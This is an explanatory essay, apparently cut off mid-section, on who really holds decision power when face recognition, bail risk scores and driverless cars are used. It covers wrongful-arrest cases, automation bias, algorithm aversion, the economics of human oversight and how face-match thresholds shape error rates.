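# Who decides when AI systems identify suspects, score defendants and drive cars

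## What it means to hold the power to decide

Police forces use software to identify people by their faces, courts use it to estimate how defendants will behave, and car companies use it to drive. In most of these uses, the law still names a person or an institution as the decision-maker. But decision power, the ability to determine an outcome regardless of who officially decides, may lie instead with the software, the people who configured it, or a remote worker.

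In August 2024 a man tried to cash a suspect cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. A local detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran a still from the security camera through a face recognition program, took the match to be Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska resident, and filed a sworn complaint. According to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*, officers arrested Osorio in Florida the following January, and he spent two weeks in custody before prosecutors accepted that he had been at work in Nebraska on the day of the bank visit and dropped the case.

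At a routine bail hearing, a judge has a few minutes, a file and a risk score, which is a number or category estimating how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. The score is high, and the judge has to choose between release and detention.

A passenger in a driverless car chooses even less. She gives a destination, and software picks the lane, the speed and when to brake. If the software can't handle a situation, a worker elsewhere may send the car advice, and the passenger may never know.

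### Delegation, and two kinds of authority

Delegation means handing a task or a choice to another agent, here a machine, with or without the right to take it back. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish it from consultation, in which a person asks a system for information but keeps the choice. A person who delegates lets the output stand without revision. By this definition, delegation depends on what a person does and requires no formal transfer of authority. A detective who calls a face match a lead and then seeks an arrest on the match alone has delegated the identification.

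The federal judge in Osorio's lawsuit, S. Chad Meredith, took a similar view in November 2026. Taking the facts as Osorio alleges them, he held that a detective may not delegate to AI the assessment of probable cause, the reasonable grounds that American law requires for an arrest. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes him as ruling that police may not arrest on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The complaint adds that Florence police policy already treated face recognition as a source of leads only and, if so, Kilmer delegated the assessment without permission.

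Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and a person can hold it while controlling very little. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic account of how this happens. Its term for actual control over what is decided is "real authority", which can more plainly be called "effective authority".

Their model has a superior, who holds the formal right to choose, and a subordinate, who investigates and proposes. Several projects are available. They all look alike at the start, and at least one would be very bad for the superior. She learns what each project is worth with probability E, and he learns it with probability e. Each probability depends on that person's effort. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best and can overrule him. If she is not, she approves whatever he proposes, because choosing blindly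 might give her the very bad project, while his favourite is worth at least something to her. In that case he has effective authority without formal authority.

With numbers, the split is easy to see. Let E be 0.2 and e be 0.9. The superior really decides in 20% of cases. The subordinate decides in (1 − 0.2) × 0.9, or 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough and nothing happens. What she gains, leaving aside the cost of her own effort, is

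EB + (1 − E)eαB,

where B is the value to her of her favourite project and α is the fraction of that value she can expect from his. If their interests lie close together, say α = 0.8, she expects about 0.78B. If they lie far apart, at α = 0.3, she expects about 0.42B. But she signs just as often in both cases, so a count of signatures cannot tell an outsider whether the arrangement is serving her well.

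Aghion and Tirole list conditions that shift control to subordinates, including overload, urgent decisions and several superiors sharing one oversight role. They also note that company directors and thesis examiners who start paying attention only when they receive a document usually have to accept it. A judge with a long list of hearings who first sees the defendant and the risk score at the same time is in a similar position.

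*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the theory to AI in companies and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers still sign off on decisions.

The model applies reasonably well to software, but not perfectly. A human subordinate may favour a different project from his superior's because he has a career and tastes of his own. Software has neither, and when its output differs from what a judge or detective needs, the cause is usually what its developers built it to predict. A more serious mismatch is that a subordinate in the model who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommend doing nothing, so the superior can infer from any proposal that somebody knows something. A face search can produce a proposal without that knowledge. Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested in 2024 after a false match,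 is suing over a search system that, according to his complaint, returns a list of possible matches. WUWF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026) reports the argument that if the real suspect is missing from the database, every name on the list is wrong. A user who cannot tell an informed proposal from an uninformed one no longer has the model's reason for approving proposals without checking them.

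### Where an outcome can be determined

The detective or judge at the end of the process is only one of the people who shape it. The outcome can depend on any of five points in that process.

| Point | What it fixes | Who usually stands there |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the system predicts or optimises | For example, whether "risk" means a missed hearing or a new arrest | Developer, sometimes with the buying agency |
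| Setting the threshold | The score above which the system reports a match or places a case in a higher category | Buying agency, or the developer through a default setting |
| Producing the output | The list of faces, the risk category, the braking command | The software, on data that the agency, developer or user supplies |
| Accepting or overriding | The arrest, the detention order, the hand on the wheel | Front-line user: detective, judge, driver |
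| Reviewing afterwards | Dismissal, damages, a recall | Courts, regulators, and the person affected, if he or she can complain |

People at the first two points settle thousands of cases at once without ever seeing a case file, while people at the fourth point see the file but often know little about the first two points.

Angela Lipps's lawsuit against the city of Fargo, North Dakota, shows how many parties can handle one facial recognition match. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, Clearview AI supplied the technology, the neighbouring West Fargo police held the licence and had received "numerous requests" from Fargo to use it, and a Fargo detective, Lucas Heck, sought the warrant. Lipps, who lives in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota, spent more than five months in jail. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial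 recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in* highlights the complaint's allegation that West Fargo police reviewed the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. If the allegation holds up, Fargo's decision to accept the match determined Lipps's arrest.

A better algorithm would not always help, either. In Jacksonville, Florida, an impersonator took photographs of a supermarket assistant manager from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer during a sting operation. Police used face recognition to correctly identify the assistant manager in the pictures, but wrongly assumed that he had sent them. The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) reports that a judge then signed the warrant on a thin investigation and prosecutors took the charges forward. The judge and prosecutors also held formal authority,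 but neither caught an error that basic investigative work would have exposed.

Sometimes the reviewer does not know that there is a software result to review. In 2021 three Maryland counties charged Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, with bank fraud, and she spent six months in jail. A bank's investigator had identified her and told Montgomery County police that the identification rested on face recognition. The Washington Post's *‘That wasn’t me’* found from their records that the police left this out when they applied for charges. Police in Anne Arundel County, who also charged her, pointed out that an independent judicial officer reviews every charge. That officer has formal authority, but when police do not tell her that software produced the identification, they make her Aghion and Tirole's uninformed superior.

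*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets out what a person needs to be a real check on an AI system's recommendation. They must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections to it, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation or pass it upwards. The paper is about research laboratories, but these requirements fit police stations and courts well enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which analyses much larger dangers, adds competence and time. The person affected often has information the approver lacks, but has no place in the process until late. Dillon told an officer by phone, before his arrest, that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Lipps wrote of her months in jail, "No one interviewed me."

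### Advising, acting unless stopped, acting and consulting

Machines and people can divide the work in three main ways, and the practical difference is what happens when the human does nothing.

When a machine only advises, nothing happens until a human acts. Face searches and risk scores formally work this way, since somebody has to apply for the warrant or sign the detention order. When a machine acts unless stopped, its choice takes effect if the human does nothing. With driver assistance, for example, the car steers and controls its speed while a human must supervise throughout and step in when something goes wrong. When a machine acts and may consult people, as a driverless car does with remote staff, the software usually determines when anyone hears about a problem, so people can judge only the situations it flags. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that letting a system act directly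 removes an opportunity for review beforehand and can change how fast things go wrong and how reversible the damage is.

These labels describe how a system is designed, but a workplace can use it differently. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) examined workers' needs around AI in healthcare, finance and management. Clinicians treated the system as an assistant, and evaluating or overriding its output was an ordinary part of the job. In finance, the system made the consequential decision and staff had to explain it to customers. The study classed some systems as managers even though they only produced recommendations, because the institution expected people to follow the recommendations and justify any departure. One participant said the recommendation "becomes the starting point".

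Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) write in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* that delegation and organisational rules can give a machine's output authority, even though the machine has no human understanding of its role. So two courts could buy the same risk score and give it very different power. One might let judges ignore the score freely, while the other requires judges who depart from it to write out their reasons, which makes following it easier.

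### How much the machine's output matters

Delegation comes in degrees. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, represents the degree as a weight between 0 and 1. The organisation carries out a blend of the AI's recommendation and an independently validated one, and the weight is the AI's share of the blend. This suits investment, where Dixon tests it, because a fund can hold some of both portfolios. But a judge must either detain a defendant or not, and with yes-or-no decisions like this the degree of delegation is visible only across many cases.

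A workable measure of influence is therefore how much the final decision would change if the machine's output changed but the case stayed the same. In an invented example, a large number of judges read the same file, with the defendant marked high risk for half of them and low risk for the other half. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second order detention, the mark's influence is 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points. An influence of zero would mean that the mark makes no difference, while 100 would mean that the judges always follow it and keep only their formal authority.

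Measuring the tool's influence on judges requires holding the case file fixed. Suppose courts detain 70% of the defendants whom the tool marks high and 20% of those it marks low. The tool may not account for all of that 50-point gap, because defendants with a high mark also tend to have longer records, which judges can read for themselves. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove influence either, since a judge who agrees with the tool nine times in ten may have reached those decisions from the file alone.

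The measure is an average, so 15 points could mean that every judge leans slightly towards the mark, or that 15% of judges obey it completely and the rest ignore it. It also does not show whether the mark made decisions better or worse.

But it also works for earlier points in the process. Suppose an agency lowers its threshold, and 200 files out of 1,000 move from low to high. If the 15-point increase in the detention rate holds for those files, judges will detain about 30 more people (200 × 0.15). A judge signs each of those orders, but the facts in the files haven't changed, and the official who lowered the threshold has met none of the 30 people. For a driverless car, it makes more sense to reverse the question and ask how much the car's movement would change if the remote worker's advice changed.

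### Two kinds of error, and the base rate

A false positive is a flag where there should be none, such as a match to the wrong man, a high score for someone who would have come to court, or hard braking for a plastic bag. A false negative is a miss, such as a pedestrian the car fails to detect. Raising a threshold generally cuts false positives and adds false negatives. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore partly choosing who bears the errors. A false match implicates an innocent person, and a missed match may leave an offender free.

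How often a flag is right also depends on the base rate, meaning how common the outcome is in the group. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 defendants would miss court if released. A tool marks 70 of them as high risk and misses the other 30 (false negatives). It also wrongly marks 180 of the remaining 900 defendants as high risk (false positives). Of the 250 people with a high mark, only 70, or 28%, would have missed court. In a city where 400 in 1,000 would miss court, the same error rates would produce 280 correct high marks and 120 wrong ones, so a high mark would be right 70% of the time. A judge in the second city should therefore give a high mark more weight, even though the tool is the same.

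People use "false positive rate" for two different fractions. Statisticians normally mean the share of harmless cases that the system flags, which in the first city is 180 out of 900, or 20%. Dillon's complaint uses the phrase for the share of flags that are wrong, which in the first city is 180 out of 250, or 72%. The complaint puts this rate at 100% when the suspect is not in the database.

Large databases widen the difference. If a system wrongly reports a match once in 1,000 comparisons, a search through 10,000 strangers' photographs will produce about ten false matches, alongside at most one correct match. WUWF reports that the search in Dillon's case flagged him as a 93% match. That score isn't the probability that he was the man in the restaurant, because that probability depends on whether the man's photograph was in the database.

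## Why people defer to a machine's output, and when they refuse to

A person who reviews a machine's output can accept it when it is wrong or reject it when it is right. Automation bias leads people to follow the output despite contrary evidence, or to miss problems that the machine does not flag. Algorithm aversion leads them to reject the machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement. Psychologists have found both, sometimes in the same professions.

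### Errors of commission, errors of omission and complacency

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. A nurse makes an error of commission when she acts on a wrong output, such as by giving the wrong dose because the software recommended it. She makes an error of omission when she overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because the software raised no alarm. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that usually works. It is a lapse of attention that may not lead to a mistake, so a complacent operator can go for months without an error if the machine makes none, while an attentive operator can still make an error of commission by believing the machine despite seeing evidence against it.

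Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues measured both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight flights of just over eight minutes. They kept a marker on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

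The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18 of them, or 3%. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed all six.

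The aid still improved performance overall because its prompts were right most of the time. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy would correctly conclude that the aid was worth having, but it would not notice how much worse its staff had become at the cases in which the aid failed.

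Professional pilots made errors similar to those of students in a laboratory, who have little at stake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely indicated an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available, but nearly all the pilots still shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

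Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, attribute such errors to a mental shortcut: people use the machine's cue instead of searching carefully for information. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already described a deeper problem with the job itself in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), arguing that designers of process plants automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which includes watching for rare failures and taking over when one happens. But research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Requiring a written log does not solve this, since operators can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

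Taking over is hard too, because skills fade without practice and a failing plant demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge also saw a contradiction in installing a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asking the operator to judge those decisions. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on operator training. *The Ironies of Automation Still Going Strong at 30* found the same problems in published cases three decades later, despite faster and more reliable technology.

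Experts with years of training can also be swayed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimates. The AI improved their results overall, but experts also replaced correct estimates with wrong ones from the AI at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11%. These rates are not directly comparable with the 65% in Skitka's experiment, which is the share of wrong instructions that students followed, whether or not they would have been right alone.

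Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency of a person's estimate to shift towards a number they have already seen. The AI's figure influenced the expert's final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier figure did. An expert can therefore move towards a wrong output without fully accepting it, and a count of accepted and rejected outputs would miss that shift.

### When an override improves the decision

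People are often right to follow a machine. Whether a reviewer should override it depends on how accurate the machine is and how well she can tell its wrong outputs from its right ones. For a decision with two options, such as detaining or releasing a defendant, the condition for overriding can be stated exactly.

Let a be the machine's accuracy, q the chance that the reviewer overrides a wrong output, and r the chance that she overrides a right one. With only two options, overriding a wrong output always gives the right answer. The final decision is right if the machine was right and the reviewer left it alone, which has probability a(1 − r), or if the machine was wrong and she overrode it, which has probability (1 − a)q. Their joint accuracy is therefore

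a(1 − r) + (1 − a)q.

Accepting every output would give an accuracy of a. Overrides improve on this only if (1 − a)q is greater than ar, which means

q/r > a/(1 − a).

If the machine is 95% accurate, the right-hand side is 0.95/0.05, or 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. At 99% accuracy, she must be more than 99 times as likely.

Overriding a machine's outputs improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of wrong outputs and rejects only 5% of right ones. In 1,000 cases at 95% accuracy, she corrects 30 of the machine's 50 errors but changes about 48 of its 950 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 93%.

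The formula weights every error equally, but in practice some are much worse than others. If accepting a wrong output does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the required ratio at 95% accuracy falls from 19 to 1.9. A detective with a face match is arguably in this position, since arresting the wrong person can do far more harm than dropping a good lead. The required ratio rises when there are more than two options, because a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer may replace it with another wrong one.

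A machine that is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 70% of the time on some recognisable type of case, where the required ratio is about 2.3. Reviewers can do more good by concentrating on those cases than by doubting every case equally. In the Wharton School's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Gérard Cachon, who studies operations there, calls knowing which tasks to leave to an AI a "third skill", alongside reviewing and fixing its output.

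Automation bias makes a reviewer reject fewer of a machine's wrong outputs, while algorithm aversion makes her reject more of its correct ones. These are separate errors, so one reviewer can make both. She may reject many outputs and still let most of the wrong ones through, and her override rate alone would not show this.

### When checking does not pay

Economists explain inattention in terms of effort and reward. Checking takes effort, and if a machine is rarely wrong, most checks find nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that gives some support for this. In it, 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels, and they were less likely to correct wrong suggestions marked as coming from an AI when a correction took extra effort. People with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer.

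Hamsa Bastani and Cachon call the employer's side of this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* explains that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI errors become rarer. A company may then rationally delay a better system, use it without human checks, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps staff engaged, even when careful people working with the better system would produce the best results.

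A simple example shows how quickly the cost rises. Suppose that checking one output costs a worker 1 unit of effort and catches half of all errors. Checking then raises the chance of a correct result by (1 − a)/2. If the employer pays a reward for each correct result, the worker gains from checking only if that reward exceeds

1/((1 − a)/2).

| Machine accuracy | Errors caught in 1,000 checks | Reward needed per correct result |
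|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | More than 20 |
| 99% | 5 | More than 200 |
| 99.9% | 0.5 | More than 2,000 |

The employer also pays this reward whenever the machine would have been right anyway. At 99% accuracy, a worker who checks would receive about 199 units per case (200 × 0.995) for effort that costs her 1 unit.

By the same calculation, at 99% accuracy each check prevents 0.005 errors on average, so it is worth making only if an error does more than 200 units of harm. A mislabelled holiday photograph probably does less, so nobody loses much by skipping the check. A wrongful arrest does vastly more harm than a few minutes of checking, but the suspect bears most of it. Inattention can therefore be reasonable for the person who is supposed to check, even when it badly harms the person who depends on the check.

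A more elaborate reward does not remove the problem. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that, to sustain a given level of effort with a simple reward, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. They also prove that under any payment rule that depends only on whether results are correct, including bonuses for a whole batch and random spot checks, required pay may grow more slowly but still has no upper limit as p approaches zero.

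Giving people authority is another way to motivate them. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts Aghion and Tirole's model by giving the employer an AI system that identifies her best option with probability E. She must decide whether the AI or a worker has final authority. If a capable AI has it, the worker may "fall asleep at the wheel", because his own research matters only when the AI finds nothing. A worker with final authority can always act on what he learns, so he has more reason to do the research.

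In this example, the employer does better by giving the worker the last word only when their interests are fairly close. Suppose E is 0.5, and the worker's favourite option is worth 1 to him while the employer's favourite is worth 0.5. Learning the options' values with probability e takes effort, which he counts as a loss of e²/2. He will then learn them 75% of the time if he has the last word and 50% of the time if the AI has it. If his favourite is worth 90% as much to the employer as her own, she can expect 80% of the best possible value when he decides and 72.5% when the AI does. If his favourite is worth only 60% as much to her, she can expect 57.5% when he decides and 65% when the AI does.

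Athey and colleagues also show that an employer might choose a less reliable AI, or one whose choices the worker dislikes, to make him work harder. These results are theoretical and depend on how strongly people respond. They also assume that the person making the final decision can decide freely, unlike a judge who must justify every departure from a risk score.

Mistaken beliefs about an AI's ability can weaken effort further. Qi and Wang's *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who divide limited effort between projects. If they judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI always improves the joint result. If they overrate it, they cut back their own effort too far, and over some range a better AI makes the joint result worse. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

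The economic account explains a bored annotator's behavior better than that of the pilots who got the false fire warning. The pilots had an alarming message to investigate and only a few indicators to compare it with, yet they did not apply the rule they later endorsed.

### Refusing good advice

Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues coined the term "algorithm aversion". In Biswas and colleagues' summary of the central finding, a few visible errors can reduce people's trust in an algorithm by more than the errors justify. People may then abandon an algorithm that still performs better than the alternative.

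In their own experiment, Biswas and colleagues gave 240 people a simulated AI system with a fixed accuracy on each of three tasks: checking grammar, planning trips and answering questions about images. People revised their beliefs about its accuracy in the right direction but only about half as far as the evidence warranted, so they can be too slow to lose trust as well as too quick. They also carried beliefs over from one task to the next. A belief 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted a starting belief 3 to 4 points higher on the next, although success at grammar is weak evidence of skill at planning trips.

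The legal scholar Andrew Keane Woods argues in *Robophobia* that legal writers rarely consider people's bias against machines, though he thinks they are right to worry that machines are biased against people. He would judge a machine by whether it does better than the current method, even if it makes some mistakes, and he argues that by this test society often refuses machines for bad reasons. Patients prefer human doctors even after researchers tell them that the computer is more effective, and doctors trust their intuition over statistical models that reliably outperform them. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Arizona's governor shut down the company's programme. He announced no comparable change in policy for human drivers, who were involved in crashes that killed about a thousand people in the state that year.

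Woods's medical examples are stronger than his comparison of crash rates. He cites Tesla's figure of one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver assistance switched on, against one per 492,000 miles for all American driving. But Tesla produced the first figure itself, and a human was supervising each of those cars, so it cannot show how safely the software drives alone. Some of the preferences he criticises may also be reasonable. He accepts that patients can value a doctor's warmth and respect, and a defendant may want a judge who can listen to her. Woods also treats excessive reliance on machines as a serious concern.

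Relying too little on a machine can do as much harm as relying on it too much. Wharton reports a study of hundreds of professional radiologists led by Alex Moehring. On its own, the AI tool outperformed about three-quarters of them, yet radiologists who could use it did no better on average than those who could not. They considered its predictions but gave them too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated the predictions as new evidence, when these were often based on information they had already seen. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal model in which the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows.

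### What predicts deference and refusal

Much of Woods's evidence concerns people who are deciding whether to accept a machine at all. Most of the automation-bias experiments give people an aid that is already running and usually right. This difference may explain a good part of the apparent conflict, because a patient can refuse a computer diagnosis by choosing a doctor, while an operator has to do extra work every time she doubts the aid.

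Reliability encourages deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In Skitka's experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility for their tasks also followed more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. The correlation does not show which caused which, since students who had relied on the aid may have described it that way afterwards.

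Experience seems to protect people somewhat from deferring to a machine. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists relied less on the AI if they had more professional experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. Those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence does not necessarily mean that they are judging independently.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. The cadets were less prone than the public to both automation bias and algorithm aversion. Their training may explain this, but the comparison cannot prove it, because people who choose a military academy may already differ from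 others. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey.

Time pressure has a less consistent effect. In the pathology experiment, it increased the weight experts gave to the AI and made the errors caused by automation bias larger, but it did not make the bias more frequent. Other studies have found that people rely less on automation when they are short of time.

False alarms and visible mistakes make people more likely to reject a machine's output, and professional pride can too. Woods cites research in which people rated doctors who used computerised aids as less competent than doctors who relied on experience and intuition. A doctor might therefore ignore a good aid to protect her reputation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She connected this with how much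 skill matters to workers, who lose status as well as practice when their job becomes monitoring.

Rejecting a machine's output can be fatal. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that output under extreme stress.

### Testing the remedies

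Skitka's team tried to reduce automation bias by telling people to check the aid's instructions, reminding them to check, and adding a second crew member, but none of these measures significantly reduced errors of either kind. The team tested 144 students, working alone or in pairs, in the same kind of flight simulation. It told some students that they could verify the instructions and others that they must. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared with each instruction.

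Teaching students about automation bias helped them reject wrong instructions, though they still followed many. Those who learned about the two kinds of error and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 (64%) under normal training. Learning about automation bias had no significant effect on omissions. A warning may prompt people to question an instruction in front of them without making them better at noticing an event they haven't been alerted to.

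Deciding before seeing the output forces a person to form an independent view, and *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a review of this research, reports that this reduces over-reliance. But the pathologists had all made independent estimates earlier, and some still gave up correct ones after seeing the AI's. The long gap may have weakened the protection, since they could easily have forgotten their first answers. Deciding first also means doing the whole task by hand, which takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save. It suits a bail hearing, where a judge can read the file before seeing the score, better than a face search, where a detective with no suspect has no answer to commit to until the software returns some names.

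Only indirect evidence supports forced delay, in which the system makes a person wait before accepting an output. If time pressure makes people rely more on a machine, extra time might reduce that reliance. But the evidence on time pressure is mixed, and a person can wait without checking the output. Delay can also cause an accident in a moving car.

According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that directs a reviewer to a particular line in a file gives her something to verify quickly, whereas one that merely sounds plausible gives her another reason to agree. Cachon's advice likewise supports making inspection faster or easier.

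Yin and colleagues propose deliberately giving workers a wrong AI output in a small share of tasks, for which the employer already knows the right answers, and paying a bonus to those who correct it. Because the employer chooses how often these tasks appear, the incentive to check no longer depends on how often the AI fails by itself.

The earlier worker's checks cost 1 unit each and catch half of errors. If 5% of her tasks contain planted errors, each check has a 2.5% chance of earning the bonus, so a bonus of just over 40 units makes checking worthwhile. The employer then pays an average of just over 1 unit per task in bonuses, however accurate the AI is. The ordinary reward for correct results cost about 199 units per task at 99% accuracy. Planting and verifying the errors adds some expense, but the saving is still large.

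This result depends on strong assumptions. Workers must be rational and alike, know how often errors are planted, and know how much effort improves their chance of finding one. They must also be unable to recognise a planted error without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest planting real past mistakes to make them harder to recognise. In their tests, the budget needed for a given statistical precision fell by roughly 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data. But the tests assumed a formula for how workers respond to pay, so they don't show that real people would behave this way.

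Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their work. In the override formula, planted errors may raise both q and r, so that workers catch more wrong outputs but also reject more right ones. An employer who pays only for catching errors could miss the harm from the higher r, and so also has to count the right outputs that workers reject.

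Planting errors is also harder in policing and courts than in data labelling. A false result in a live bail hearing could keep someone in jail, so a court would have to use practice files or remove the error before any order took effect. Judges who could tell practice files from real ones might check only the practice files. Risk scores are especially hard to test this way because the tester has to know that the planted score is wrong, and nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have come to court.

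## How a face recognition system arrives at a match

A detective can accept or reject only the faces that the software shows her. Which faces appear depends on the photograph she submits, the pictures in the database and a threshold that somebody chose before the case began.

### From photograph to score

The software first finds a face in the picture, then converts it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate* attributes the technology's recent improvements to deep convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of calculation. Developers train such a network on a large collection of photographs until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists and pictures of different people do not.

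Next, the software compares the new template with stored ones and gives each pair a similarity score. If there is a threshold, the system returns only the faces that score above it. Otherwise, it returns the highest-scoring faces as a ranked candidate list. Police can also combine a threshold with a limit on the length of the list.

The person running the search can also affect the result. The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec program that British police use to search their national database. Its report, *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), describes 28 photographs that gave odd results at first, some because the program had picked up a small face in the background. The testers used a tool that lets an operator mark the eyes by hand and search again.

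Each program has its own scale for similarity scores, so a threshold that is strict on one may be lenient on another.

### One face, a database or a crowd

A one-to-one check, such as unlocking a phone with a face, compares a person with a single stored picture, so there is only one chance of a false match.

A search for an unknown person compares one picture with a whole database. British police call this retrospective facial recognition. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts their national database at about 19 million custody images, which police search around 25,000 times a month.

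Live recognition scans everyone who passes a camera and compares each face with a watchlist, which may have only a few thousand entries. Western Australia's police used a list of around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026) reports lists of 1,942 and 4,867 entries at the Welsh port of Holyhead. Some British officers can also photograph a person they have stopped and search a watchlist from a phone.

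Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* points out that a live alert may locate someone police already have a warrant to arrest, while a retrospective search may give them the name of their first suspect in a case.

As long as false matches are rare, they increase roughly in proportion to the number of stored faces a system searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) estimates that, at a threshold of 55, Apollo 4 would wrongly flag one passer-by in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 faces, and one in 5,700 with a watchlist of 18,000.

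Raising Corsight's threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves false alerts. An officer who made the watchlist ten times longer would therefore have to raise the threshold by nearly 12 points to keep the number of false alerts the same. The system would then miss more of the people police were looking for.

### What the threshold settles

For the Cognitec test, the laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

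| Threshold | Searches that find a person who is in the database | Searches that return somebody when the person is absent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% |

Without a threshold, the program put the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for people in the database, but it also returned somebody in every search for a person who was not in it. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds less than one more person in every hundred, and makes a search for an absent person about 12 times as likely to return a stranger.

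Police searches are harder than this test. The volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, while a still from a security camera may be dark, blurred or taken from above. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the test database, so each search is more likely to turn up a lookalike.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known comparison of face recognition algorithms. According to The Conversation, the 16 leading algorithms all miss fewer than 1% of the people they should find when testers hold false positives at 0.3%. Eurasia Review notes that NIST's one-to-many results vary with the algorithm, the test conditions and the demographic group. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* reports that a British parliamentary briefing cites NIST for an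 error rate that increases by more than 9% outside a testing environment. A police force therefore can't assume that its own searches will be as accurate as NIST's tests.

### How often a returned face is right

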